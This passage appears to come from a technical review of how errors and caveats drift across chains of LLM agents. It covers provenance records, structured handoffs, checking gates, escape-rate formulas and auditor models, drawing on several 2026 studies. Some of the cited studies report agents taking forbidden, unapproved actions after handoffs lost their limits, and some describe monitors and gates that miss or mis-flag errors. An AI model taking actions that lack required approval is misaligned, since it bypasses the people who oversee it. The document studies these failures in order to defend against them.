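Developers can roughly estimate w for their own pipeline by planting conflicts between the source and the predecessor's text. They change one fact in the predecessor's text, for example a battery life from 15 hours to 12, and leave the source as it is. Over many such facts, the share of outputs that give the source's version is the estimate. Repeating the test with longer sources, and with the fact at the beginning, middle and end, shows at what length or position the agent stops using the source. Yu and colleagues ran a related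 test by giving some agents a wrong or partly masked picture early in the chain, and chains with the visual relay recovered better than those without. A text version of the test should include deleted facts as well as altered ones, because an agent that corrects a wrong number may still fail to notice a missing one.

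## Does it help to send each claim with a record of its origin and status?

Re-anchoring gives an agent the source, and the agent must find the relevant part. A *provenance record* does something similar for a single claim, using structured data sent with the claim that lists its origin, what evidence exists, whether that evidence supports the claim, and which agents have handled it.

Such records are older than language models. The World Wide Web Consortium has a general model for them called PROV, which the PROV-AGENT system extends to AI agents. Scholars of hadith, the reported sayings of the Prophet Muhammad, judge a report partly by the people who passed it on. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes adapting this method to decide how far to trust a claim that has come through several agents.

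### One claim with and without a record

Suppose a customer writes in a forum that the strap of Watch A contains recycled plastic, and nobody has checked. In a chain that passes on only text, the first agent writes, "The strap contains recycled plastic." The second turns this into "a sustainable strap made of recycled plastic", and the third writes that the manufacturer uses ocean plastic to reduce waste. The fourth agent can't tell that this began as a forum post. With a record, it would receive the following:

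| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The strap contains recycled plastic. |
| Support status | Not enough information |
| Source | A customer's post in a forum |
| Evidence | None |
| Transmission history | Agent 1 took the claim from the post; agents 2 and 3 passed it on |

The fourth agent can now leave the claim out, attribute it to a customer or ask for a check. It can also ignore the status, since the record doesn't verify the claim.

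A complete record may still mislead. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracing methods, separates five conditions that current systems often mix up: a citation is present, the source is relevant, the source supports the claim, the source contradicts the claim, and evidence is omitted. If an agent cites the manufacturer's page about straps for a claim about recycled plastic in them, the citation is relevant, but it doesn't support the claim unless the page mentions recycled plastic.

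### Five hops with unsupported claims

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared chains of agents with and without a record of each claim's origin and status. From FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, they used only claims labeled "not enough info", which means the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts them. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 500 claims. Each claim went through five agents, and the researchers repeated every run with three random seeds.

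The chains used five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. In the same-model chains, one model filled all five positions. The mixed chain always ran in the order Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Granite.

Every agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one, although none received new evidence to check claims against. In the text-only chains, each agent saw its predecessor's text and returned plain text. In the other chains, each agent received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and returned all of these as JSON, a text format with named fields.

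A two-way entailment check sorted each output into five classes: equivalent to the original claim, expanded (an addition), contracted (a loss), contradicted, and drifted or lost (neither keeping nor contradicting the claim). The researchers set the thresholds using 145 outputs with human-reviewed labels. They also split each output into short factual units and computed the share that neither the original claim nor the evidence supported.

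| Result at hop five | Same model, text only | Same model, with record | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Expanded | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Contracted | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Contradicted | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Drifted or lost | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |
| Unsupported share of the output | 0.311 | 0.021 | 0.590 | 0.029 |
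| Embedding distance from the original | 0.104 | 0.006 | 0.194 | 0.007 |

The differences are very large and appear in every measure. By hop five in the mixed chain, unsupported detail made up more than half of the average output without records and about 3% with them. The text-only mixed chain deteriorated most at the fourth hop, where the share of equivalent outputs fell from 79.27% to 41.60%. Because the order of the models was fixed, it is impossible to tell how much of this drop was due to Mistral and how much to its position.

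### Copying as an explanation for the gain

The records also changed the task. An agent in a text-only chain had to summarize a single sentence, which left little to do except reword it or add to it. An agent with a record had to fill in a claim field, and the easiest way was to copy the claim it received.

The results at the first hop support this explanation. At that point, the agents in both kinds of chain were still working from the original claim, so no handoff had lost anything that a record could restore. Yet in the same-model chains, 98.07% of outputs with records were equivalent to the original, compared with 74.73% without. That 23-point gap is about two thirds of the 34-point gap at hop five. Over the next four hops, the text-only chains lost another 12 points and the chains with records lost 1, a pattern that copying would also produce.

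The mixed chain provides more direct evidence. With records, every output of the first three agents was equivalent to the original, and the average embedding distance rounded to 0.000. Without records, the same three models reached distances of 0.019, 0.028 and 0.057. Even light rewording usually changes an embedding slightly, so the agents with records probably copied nearly every claim word for word.

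The transmission history may also have contributed. If it included earlier wordings of the claim, the agents could see the original again, so the experiment partly tested re-anchoring.

The result still has some use, because copying is the right behaviour when a claim only needs to get from one end of a chain to the other. But a simple program can copy a sentence without error, and developers use language models because they want a briefing or an email at the end. Cao and Dou did not test whether records keep claims stable when agents have to rewrite them, and they leave the effect of the individual components to future work.

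Separating the possible causes would require further conditions with the same claims, models and seeds:

| Control condition | What the agent receives | What it returns | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim field only | The claim in JSON, without metadata | A claim field in JSON | The effect of the format |
| Copy instruction | The claim as plain text | Plain text, with an instruction to repeat the claim unchanged | The effect of copying |
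| Placebo record | The claim with irrelevant fields, such as a file number and a language | The same fields in JSON | Whether the content of the record matters |
| Record with free summary | The full record | A plain-text summary | Whether the record helps an agent that has to write |

If the claim field alone also kept about 97% of outputs equivalent, the metadata would have added almost nothing to the claims' stability. A further series of runs could remove one field at a time. Another could give the same claim a status of "supported" in half of the runs, which should change the wording if agents use the status. In the most realistic test, agents would write a paragraph combining several supported and unsupported claims, and the test would measure how often a reader could still tell them apart.

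### How many records survived

Cao and Dou counted a record as preserved if the output was valid JSON containing a claim, the status, source and evidence matched what the agent had received, and the history fitted the current hop. In the same-model chains, between 84.32% and 93.57% of records were preserved at each hop, with 91.45% at hop five. In the mixed chain, the rates by hop were 100%, 100%, 99.67%, 64.60% and 99.93%.

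The score compares each output with the metadata supplied at that hop, so an agent that faithfully copied a damaged record would pass. The jump from 64.60% at hop four to 99.93% at hop five therefore does not mean that the last agent repaired the records. The share of records that passed at every hop must be lower than the final score. In the mixed chain, it must be between 64.20% and 64.60%, because 64.60% passed at hop four and the failures at the other hops add up to only 0.40%. For the same-model chains, it could be anywhere from 52% to 84%, based on the published rates.

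The claims were much more stable than the records. At hop four of the mixed chain, 95.80% of the claims were still equivalent to the original, so at least 31% of the outputs had an equivalent claim but a failed record. Some of these failures may be harmless formatting errors, since invalid JSON and an incorrect source both count as failures. They still matter to a developer who wants to trace a claim back through the chain.

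### When a fact travels without its caveats

FEVER claims are single sentences. In a longer document, the context a reader needs to interpret a claim is often in another sentence, and a summary can omit it without stating anything false. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured how such omissions affect investment decisions.

The researchers collected 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, all from large US companies in the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. Language models compressed each document into 20 bullet points, about 4% of its length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then read either the original or the bullet points and estimated the probability that the evidence pointed to a fall of more than 5% in the share's return over the next quarter, a rise of more than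 5%, or a change in between. The researchers averaged three readings and counted a flip when the most probable outcome changed.

When models reread the same text, they changed 7.0% of their decisions for filings and 5.7% for calls. After GPT-5.4-mini had compressed the documents with a simple prompt, they changed 31.5% and 24.9%. All four models the researchers tried as compressors led to more than twice as many changed decisions as rereading did. Allowing up to 40 bullet points did not bring the rate of changed decisions down to the rereading rate.

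To find out why, Lee and colleagues split the documents into atomic facts and separated headline facts from those that qualify them, such as caveats, comparisons and offsetting developments. Qualifying facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. The researchers then added missing facts back to summaries that had flipped a decision. Adding qualifying facts restored the original decision in 37% of cases for filings, compared with 16% to 19% for the same number of boilerplate or random facts. For calls, where the summaries had kept more of the context, qualifying facts restored it in 33% of cases, compared with 19% to 27% for the other facts. Missing qualifying facts therefore explain part of the problem, but restoring them did not reverse most of the flips.

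One remedy was a prompt that asked the compressor to keep whatever readers need to interpret a point, such as the previous year's figure next to this year's. It reduced flips from 31.5% to 21.2% for filings, but the reduction for calls, from 24.9% to 22.1%, is too small to distinguish from chance. The prompt also specified the judgement that would follow and asked the compressor to preserve its direction, so the gain for filings may not come only from keeping this context.

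In the other remedy, two models independently wrote such summaries. An agent then checked their disagreements against the source and chose one summary without changing it. For example, on a call, management at the defence company Lockheed Martin said that a possible missile-defence contract, Golden Dome, was not yet quantifiable. One summary listed it among the main sources of new growth. The agent chose the other, which kept the uncertainty and a warning about older programmes. Flip rates were 19.5% for filings and 19.9% for calls, not significantly better than with the improved prompt alone. In preliminary trials, the researchers had let the agent edit the summaries, but its edits tended to break the context that the summaries had preserved.

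The study covers a single compression, so it doesn't show how the loss grows over several hops. It also treats the model's decision on the full text as the reference, and that decision may be wrong. A trial in a commercial forecasting product addressed the second problem by comparing forecasts with later returns. The correlation was 8.3% higher with the audited summaries than with the original documents and 23.8% higher than with simple summaries. These are relative changes, and the paper does not give the correlations themselves.

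### Structured and free-text handoffs compared

A structured format could prevent such losses by reserving a place for caveats. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, tested this with 36 invented workplace scenarios. Each contains facts that the next agent needs and "boundary markers", phrases that limit how that agent may use information. Some markers restrict the audience ("for the coordinator only") or forbid a disclosure. Others are hedges ("not confirmed") or statements of ownership ("Alex told me this privately"). A judge model scored how well each marker survived one handoff, from 0 for absent to 1 for fully preserved.

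| Format of the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.976 | 0.781 | 0.939 |
| Free text with an instruction to keep markers | 0.959 | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| Template with fixed sections | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.941 |
| JSON with typed fields | 0.938 | 0.834 | 0.847 |

The JSON format did worse than free text for two of the three models, even though its outputs were at least four times as long as the transcripts. Part of the difference comes from paraphrasing, which scores 0.75. With DeepSeek, JSON lost 4% of the markers completely, compared with 11% for free text. The template did at least slightly better than free text with every model. But the transcripts averaged only 29 words, so the agents had little reason to drop anything.

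When the researchers limited handoffs to 25 words, average marker survival fell to between 0.56 and 0.69, while survival of ordinary facts stayed above 0.97. Survival of hedges was 0.48 with GPT-5-mini and 0.38 with DeepSeek. For ownership statements it was only 0.29 and 0.08, but these two figures are based on just ten statements.

Wang and colleagues also ran a type of control that Cao and Dou's experiment lacked. They gave each fact a field listing the audiences that may receive it. With correct lists, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek disclosed no sensitive facts in 48 trials each. With the entries reversed, they disclosed sensitive facts in 44 and 38 trials respectively, so the benefit came from the fields' content. But the researchers had filled in the correct lists from their own answer key, whereas an agent would have to work them out. When the researchers introduced errors into 5% of the entries,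 leaks occurred in 2 or 3 of the 48 trials, and with errors in 30%, they occurred in 11 to 15.

A handoff can mention a limit on action without presenting it as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied office tasks in which a reviewer has correctly found that an action must wait, for instance because an approval is missing. A full handoff contains the instruction to stop, the missing condition, the person who can resolve it and a safe alternative. After compression over several simulated hops, 97.2% of handoffs no longer presented the limit as binding, and the final agent chose the forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. When compression kept the structure of the record, the figures were 27.8% and 0%. Each experimental condition had 72 cases, and a single model call simulated all the hops, so this is weaker evidence than a real chain would provide.

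Sun and colleagues then tested the components separately by adding them back to damaged handoffs:

| Restored component | Forbidden action |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Missing condition | 73.4% |
| Person responsible | 21.9% |
| Safe alternative | 10.9% |
| Instruction to stop | 0.0% |
| All four | 0.0% |

Telling the agent that approval was missing helped very little, but telling it to stop was enough. The size of this difference depends partly on the setup, because the final agent had instructions to respect explicit blockers and treat caveats as non-blocking. A later agent also still needs the other components, because the instruction to stop doesn't include how to resolve the problem.

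Evidence from longer tasks is less favourable to structure alone. *Handoff Debt* (2026) examines coding agents that take over interrupted work. In several conditions, free-form summaries were competitive with structured notes. The structured notes were easier to inspect and filter because they listed what had changed, what evidence the agent had seen, and what remained uncertain.

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, eight agents explored a small world with hidden rules, one after another, and each left a 300-character note for the next. Asking the agents to record their evidence, or to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed and ruled out, changed little. Letting them write each note from the full record of earlier attempts recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss was largest. A field for evidence is of little use if the agent writing the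 note no longer has the evidence or has not yet understood it.

### What should travel word for word

None of these studies compared exact copying with paraphrase for each type of content. Together, though, they suggest copying an item word for word when it is short, small changes in wording would change its meaning, and a later agent could not reconstruct it.

Numbers belong in this group, but only with their unit, what they measure and what they are being compared with. Without that context, a number can be copied correctly while its meaning changes, as happened with the 50,000 in the translation experiment.

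A handoff should include each constraint as an explicit instruction, along with the condition that lifts it. In another test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini disclosed a sensitive fact in 35 of 48 trials when the handoff included advice to "use discretion", and in 2 of 48 when it included an explicit ban on disclosure.

Hedges and other qualifiers are best kept in the same field as the claim they limit, because an agent short on space can easily drop a separate list of caveats. Each claim's support status should take one of a few fixed values. Only an agent that has checked the evidence should be able to change that status, because a wrong status is worse than a missing one if later agents rely on it.

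Software can do most of this by storing each record under an identifier and attaching it to the claim at every hop, so that no model has to reproduce the source or the history. This would have prevented the record failures at hop four of Cao and Dou's mixed chain. But a claim can then change while its record stays the same. Suppose someone confirms that the strap contains recycled plastic, and the status becomes "supported". If a later agent writes that the strap consists entirely of ocean plastic and keeps the identifier, the new claim is also marked "supported", although nobody has checked it. The record therefore has to include the exact wording that someone checked, and the pipeline has to compare the current sentence with it.

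## At which steps should outputs be compared with the source?

A *gate* is a check between two agents that can flag, correct or block a text before the next agent receives it. A pipeline that compares each new sentence with a checked wording already contains a simple gate. A gate's *escape rate* is the share of errors reaching it that it fails to catch. How well a gate works depends on its position in the chain, what it compares the text with, and what it can do about a mismatch.

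### How a gate works

Suppose the source reads, "Watch A withstands pool water but not salt water. Its battery lasted 15 hours in the laboratory." An agent rewrites this as "Watch A is waterproof in pools and in the sea, and its glass is scratch-proof." The gate splits the new sentence into atomic claims, looks for the source passage about each one, and decides whether the source supports it.

| Claim in the output | Comparison with the source | What the gate can do |
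|---|---|---|
| Watch A is waterproof in pools. | Supported | Pass it on |
| Watch A is waterproof in the sea. | Contradicted | Return it to the agent with the sentence about salt water |
| The glass of Watch A is scratch-proof. | Neither supported nor contradicted | Delete it, look for evidence, or mark it as unverified |

The battery life is missing from the table because it is missing from the output. To catch such losses, the gate also needs the reverse comparison, from the source to the output.

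When the gate in *From Spark to Fire* (2026) finds a contradiction, it holds back the whole message and returns the rejected claims to the agent that wrote them, with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite. It then checks the new version. The number of attempts is limited so the exchange cannot go on forever. After the last attempt, the gate removes any claim that still contradicts the record and passes on unresolved claims with a warning.

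A correction is also a rewrite and can do new damage, as the agent's edits did in Lee and colleagues' study of company filings. *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for summarising patient records, limits this risk by revising only the passages that are weakly supported by the record. It stops when further changes bring little improvement or after a fixed number of rounds.

### Comparing with the source or with the previous text

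A gate could compare each text with the source or with the text one hop earlier. The second option is often more convenient, because the previous text is short and already at hand. But it allows small changes to add up. Suppose five agents in a row each raise the battery life by 4%, and the gate accepts differences of up to 5%:

| Hop | Battery life in the text | Difference from the previous text | Difference from the source |
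|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6 hours | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 16.2 hours | 4% | 8% |
| 3 | 16.9 hours | 4% | 12% |
| 4 | 17.5 hours | 4% | 17% |
| 5 | 18.2 hours | 4% | 22% |

A gate that compares each version only with the previous one passes all five, while a gate that compares each version with the source stops the chain at hop 2. Comparing neighbouring versions would keep the total change below 5% over five hops only if the limit per hop were just under 1%, and the gate would then reject a change as small as rounding 15.2 hours to 15.

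Omissions add up in the same way. If each agent drops one in ten of the claims it receives, the fifth agent's output contains 90% of the claims in the fourth's but only 59% of those in the source.

Additions can accumulate even when each text is checked against the one before it, because real entailment checks let small leaps through. A check may accept "can cause headaches" as a paraphrase of "may cause headaches", and at the next hop accept "causes headaches" as a paraphrase of "can cause headaches". If each text strictly followed from the one before it, the last would follow from the source and additions would not accumulate.

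Comparing each text with the previous one still helps find the hop where a change happened. A pipeline can compare a text with the source to decide whether it is acceptable, and with the previous text to decide which agent should repair it.

The reference can also drift. In *From Spark to Fire*, the gate compares new claims with a record of confirmed ones and adds any that follow from it. If the entailment model wrongly accepts a claim, later claims are checked against that error too. Always checking against the original source, kept separate from the accepted claims, would prevent this.

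### Gates in a chain of financial analysts

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) provides the most direct test of gates, using a chain of four agents. The Researcher, the only agent that works from the company filings, extracts figures from them. An Analyst calculates changes and ratios from those figures, a Writer turns the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer checks the report for internal consistency.

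The tasks came from FinanceBench, a set of expert-answered questions about real filings. The researchers used 140 questions and planted 346 numerical errors in the Researcher's output, two or three per question. They raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

They then ran the chain in three versions, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as every agent. The first had no check. In the second, a check after the Reviewer could detect errors but not correct them. In the third, a gate after each of the first three agents marked false figures and gave the next agent the values to use. The check and the gates all used the same program, which compares numbers with a tolerance of 2% and uses no language model.

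| Result | No check | Check at the end | Gates between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors replaced by the correct value | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality on a scale from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Even without any check, almost 40% of the planted errors disappeared. A short report doesn't use every figure, so the Analyst or the Writer may have left some out. A falling error count can therefore reflect deletion as well as correction, as it did in the chains of Jamshidi and colleagues. The rate of correct values, which roughly doubled, is better evidence that the gates repaired some errors.

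### How a false figure becomes a conclusion

Singh and Pawar illustrate the process with Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true value is $63.1 billion, but the Researcher's text gives $71.2 billion. The Analyst calculates an 8.3% increase over the previous year. The Writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer, which does not have the filings, approves the report because it is internally consistent.

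The implied figure for the previous year is about $65.7 billion, so with the correct value, costs would have fallen by 4%. One wrong number led to an explanation for an increase that didn't happen.

Each step makes the comparison harder. A program can check the $71.2 billion by looking it up in the filing. The 8.3% doesn't appear there, so a gate has to identify which two figures the Analyst used and repeat the calculation. "Significant cost headwinds" contains no number, and the claim about the supply chain needs its own evidence.

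In this example, the Writer also repeats the $71.2 billion, which a simple program could still find. If the Writer had kept only the growth rate and the headwinds, a search for the planted number would find nothing. Singh and Pawar appear to have measured survival with such a search, since they attribute a gap in the initial count to numbers written in different units. Some reports counted as free of errors may therefore contain conclusions drawn from a false figure. This could make the gates look more effective than they are if agents deleted the flagged number but kept what earlier agents had inferred from it.

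### Does timing explain the difference?

Singh and Pawar conclude that when outputs are checked matters more than whether they are checked at all. They argue that their design varies only the position of the check. But the gated version had three checks instead of one, and its gates could pass corrections to the next agent, while the end check could not change the report. The fall from 58.4% to 16.2% therefore combines the effects of timing, repetition and the ability to pass on corrections.

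The end check changed nothing, so reports that went through it should differ from reports with no check only by chance. The 2.3-point difference in survival is therefore probably noise, and it is weak evidence about how useful a final check can be.

Another experiment in the same paper better isolates how timing affects detection. The researchers ran a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents without gates and applied a number-matching program to each agent's text. It detected 91.9% of the planted errors in the Researcher's text, 73.1% in the Analyst's, 65.0% in the Writer's and 67.1% in the Reviewer's. Detection also fell along the chain when a language model acted as judge. Timing matters, but two thirds of the errors were still detectable at the end, and a final check that could send the report back might have removed many of them.

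In *From Spark to Fire*, detecting false claims early was of almost no use without a way to act on them. The study planted false claims in teams of agents and tested a gate that inspects messages and can block or return them, switching off parts of the gate in turn. Without any defence, 2.2% of runs ended free of the false claim. When the gate inspected messages throughout the run but could not block or return them, the share was 3.1%, despite using almost five times as many tokens. The complete gate, in its strictest setting, kept 94% of runs clean on average in the main tests.

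Sun and colleagues tested the reverse combination, a late check that can change the outcome, on office tasks. They gave a final agent damaged handoffs that no longer presented a missing approval as a reason to stop. The agent chose the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. Instructing it to check for authorisation before acting reduced this to 1.6%. The tasks are very different from financial reports, but the result shows that such a check can work well at the last step.

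### Escape rates and overlapping misses

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for predicting how many errors get through a chain of n agents. If s(k) is the escape rate at the boundary after agent k, then

P(survival) = s(1) · s(2) · … · s(n−1)

They derive the escape rates from the share of the 346 errors that each gate detected:

| Agent | Planted errors present in its text, no check | Planted errors present in its text, with gates | Detected by the gate after this agent | Detected, as a share of errors still present |
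|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |
| Reviewer | 60.7% | 16.2% | No gate | No gate |

The formula gives a survival rate of 10.6% (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893), compared with a measured rate of 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to rounding and format changes that hide an error from the gate, but the detection rates already include such misses.

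The rates also have the wrong denominator. An escape rate should count only errors that reach the gate, and many had disappeared before the Writer's output. The last column of the table corrects for this, assuming that the gates detected only errors still present in the text. By this measure, the gate after the Writer missed 57% of the errors that reached it, compared with the paper's figure of 89.3%. With the corrected rates, the formula predicts a survival rate of about 3%, even further from the measured value.

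The formula's main problem is that it assumes misses are independent. If they were, 89% of the 346 errors should have triggered at least one gate, but only 266 (76.9%) did. The gate after the Researcher caught 261 of these by itself. The two later gates caught only 5 of the 85 errors it missed, or 6%.

This is to be expected from three copies of the same program. If the program can't read a number's format at one hop, it may also fail to read it two hops later. *Exploring Robust Multi-Agent Workflows for Environmental Data Management* (2026) uses a similar formula for a pipeline that publishes research data. If each of k checks catches a share q of the errors, a share (1 − q)^k passes all of them. With q = 0.8 and three checks, 0.8% of errors get through if the misses are independent, but 20% if all three checks miss the same errors. The pipeline combines a validating program, a review by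 another agent and a human decision. These checks should have fewer misses in common than three identical ones, though they may still all miss some of the same errors.

A simple extension of the formula includes such blind spots. Let b be the share of errors that none of the checks can detect:

P(escape) = b + (1 − b)(1 − q)^k

With b = 0.2 and q = 0.8, 36% of errors escape one gate, 23% escape two and 21% escape three. Adding more gates cannot reduce this share below 20%. Reducing b requires a different method or a better reference.

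### Detection is not removal

In the table above, the gate after the Researcher detected 75.4% of the planted errors, yet 70.2% were still present in the Analyst's text. The gate missed only 24.6%, so at least about 46% of the planted errors appeared in the Analyst's text after being flagged. The Analyst may have mentioned some of these false numbers only to reject them, but it presumably used others despite the correction.

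The gate after the Analyst flagged 179 errors, at least 174 of which the previous gate had already caught. Its repeated corrections may still have helped to remove those errors. The share of errors present fell by 46 percentage points between the Analyst's text and the Writer's, compared with 26 in the chain without checks. Singh and Pawar rate the gate after the Researcher above the two later gates combined. That is true for detecting errors, but a run with only that gate would be needed to show whether it is also true for removing them.

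In 87 of the 266 detected cases, the false value disappeared from the report but the correct one did not replace it. The gates only added a note to the text and relied on the next agent to follow it. Singh and Pawar suggest supplying the correct value directly. For a figure copied from a source, a program could also replace the number, provided the pipeline then repeats any calculation that used the false one.

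Such gaps may explain why the reports with gates received the lowest quality score, 3.93 compared with 4.44 for the end check. The score measures internal consistency without access to the filings, so a coherent report about an invented cost increase can score higher than an accurate one with a missing number. Chance may also have contributed. The end check could not have improved the reports, yet the version with no check scored only 4.16. If chance can produce this difference of 0.28 between two equivalent pipelines, it could also account for much of the 0.23 difference between no check and the gates.

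### What the gates compared the figures with

How well a gate works depends on the reference it checks against. Singh and Pawar used three references for the stage-by-stage experiment: the experts' answers, the passages containing the evidence, and the Researcher's output before they planted errors in it. They do not separately specify what the gates used. If the gates used the same material, they had access to an error-free copy of the text they were checking.

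A real pipeline usually has the filings but no clean copy or expert answers. A gate must find the right figure among hundreds, for the right year and in the right unit, and a false value may happen to match an unrelated number. Any mistakes the Researcher made on its own would also count as correct in the clean copy. The 75.4% detection rate is therefore probably optimistic for numerical errors of this size. Smaller errors would be harder to detect, and any below 2% would fall within the tolerance.

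The study reports only one false alarm in 266 interventions. But 266 is also the number of planted errors that at least one gate detected, so the count seems to cover only the places with a planted error. It may leave out alarms about correct figures elsewhere.

### When the gate itself is wrong

*Maat* (Elina, 2026), a company's account of its own product, describes a study in which false alarms were a serious problem. Maat compares every handoff with a fixed contract that lists, for example, permitted discounts, approved suppliers and required fields. If the contract allows a 10% discount and an agent enters 40%, Maat stops the handoff, even if the arithmetic on the invoice is correct. The check uses no language model, so the same input always leads to the same decision.

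The tests covered six simulated workflows, from invoicing to hospital triage, with 6 to 15 agents and planted defects. All agents used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The original version of the paper reported better results with gates in every workflow. An audit then found that three of the six scoring programs gave full marks whenever a gate stopped the work early, even if the alarm was false.

A manual review found that 35 of 94 stops were false alarms. In the hospital workflow, 16 of 22 stops had no connection to a verified defect. When Elina counted such stops as failed work, four of the six workflows scored worse with gates than without them. The hospital workflow scored 61% lower with gates. The other two of the six workflows improved by about 8% each.

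Faults in the checking program, not the agents, caused the false alarms. Such a program must not, for example, treat a reordered list as a changed one. A fixed rule also repeats its mistake every time the same input recurs. The company has since corrected the faults and tested the corrections on saved outputs, but it had not yet repeated the experiment with live agents when it published the revision.

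Developers can find many such faults by running a new gate in a mode that only records its decisions, then reading the flagged cases before letting the gate block anything. For any published result, it's worth asking how many correct texts the gate blocked and what happened to them.

### Changes in wording

Both experiments planted errors in structured data or figures, where a program can compare exact values. Drift in ordinary text often keeps the subject but changes what the text requires. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the source forbids sending a document until a security review has approved it. The handoff still mentions the approval but calls it a formality that need not delay the deadline. A gate that searches for the word "approval" would pass this text. The gate has to check whether the handoff still forbids the agent from sending the document without approval.

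Repairing the handoff had a broader effect than a late check. When Sun and colleagues restored all four components of the damaged handoffs, the final agent took no forbidden action, and it recognised the obstacle in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%. The late authorisation check prevented nearly as many forbidden actions but left 95.3% of the handoffs damaged, so any other agent that later relied on them without that check would face the original problem.

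Checking only the final agent's actions can also miss damage. After a light summary, 25% of handoffs had lost the force of the requirement, but the final agent took no forbidden action. These rates don't describe ordinary pipelines, because the researchers deliberately used conditions that put pressure on the requirement, such as fitting it into an existing plan.

*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) looks for changes that agents make without any planted error. When a long task fills an agent's context, the agent writes a summary and continues from it. The study compares statements about permissions in these summaries with a separate list of permissions and a log of events. In one example, a user had rejected a single action, but the agent's summary stated a general rule that such actions need approval. To test whether a sentence affects what the agent does next, the researchers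 return to the moment of the summary, remove or replace the sentence, and let the agent continue several times.

This design provides a reference that no model has rewritten, which a gate needs to check wording. The study measures the problem but does not insert gates between agents. *SAFE* (2026) corrects text as a model produces it, checking each step of an argument against evidence passages before the model writes the next one. But the steps belong to a single answer, and the evidence stays available throughout.

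There is still no experiment in which several agents rewrite ordinary documents, with nothing planted in them, and the final texts are compared with and without gates. The comparison should count lost claims as well as unsupported ones. A third version, with gates that record their findings without triggering corrections, would show how much of any improvement comes from the corrections.

### Where to put a limited number of gates

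Singh and Pawar recommend checking the first handoff first, while facts are still easy to match. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, recommend starting with the last step. They introduced faults into more than 100 workflows by changing instructions, removing context or replacing outputs. Faults at the last step did the most damage to the final answer, followed by faults at the first. Faults in the middle did the least because later agents often corrected them. Their system checks answers with further model calls, such as a critique or a vote among several answers, rather than by comparing them with a source.

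The two recommendations apply to different cases. In the financial experiment, every error entered the chain before the first gate, so that gate could have caught any of them. In a chain that drifts, every agent can add errors. Suppose each of four agents introduces 10 errors per 100 reports, and all of them last until the end. A gate after the first agent that detects 75% of the errors reaching it catches 7.5 of the 40, while a final gate that detects only 19% catches 7.6.

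An early gate still has an advantage that this count leaves out, because correcting one false figure before the calculations begin prevents every false growth rate and explanation that would follow from it. With two gates, it therefore makes sense to put one after an agent turns the source into notes or figures and the other before the text leaves the pipeline. The final gate needs access to the source, a way to send the text back for correction, and enough time to check it again afterward.

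Further checks are most useful at steps that combine several texts. Ro and colleagues found that steps with more inputs were more vulnerable, and Singh and Pawar recommend checks there and before an agent saves something to shared memory. An error in a draft affects the agents further down the chain, but an error in shared memory can reach every agent that later consults that memory.

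## Can an auditor model detect that the meaning has changed?

A program can check whether two figures match, but it can't recognize that calling an approval a formality cancels it. To catch such changes in meaning, developers use an *auditor model*, a language model that judges other agents' outputs. Some auditors receive the source along with the text, while others receive only the text and judge whether it is plausible and consistent.

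Suppose the source is again "Watch A withstands pool water but not salt water. Its battery lasted 15 hours in the laboratory." The chain returns "Watch A withstands pool water. Its battery lasted 12 hours in the laboratory, enough for a full day and night of continuous use."

| Fault in the text | Auditor without the source | Auditor with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve hours can't cover a day and a night | Can detect the contradiction, but not which half is wrong | Can detect it and see that neither half matches the source |
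| The battery life changed from 15 to 12 hours | Has no reason to doubt the figure itself | Can detect it by comparing the figures |
| The limit about salt water is missing | Can only guess that such a limit might exist | Can detect it, if it looks for what is missing |

An auditor without the source cannot recover what earlier agents removed, and neither can an agent that sees only its predecessor's text.

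### Auditing a financial report without the filings

Besides gates that only matched numbers, Singh and Pawar tested language models as auditors. They told OpenAI's GPT-4o to act as a forensic financial auditor and flag suspicious claims, without giving it the company filings or the correct answers. It detected 72.0% of the 346 planted errors in the Researcher's text, 60.4% in the Analyst's, 53.2% in the Writer's and 50.9% in the Reviewer's.

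Some of this decline probably occurred because later agents had dropped or converted the figures, not because the errors had become more convincing. The published totals allow a rough separation of these two effects. Among the errors that the number-matching program could still find in the text, GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 72% at the first stage to 62% at the last, which is about half of the overall drop.

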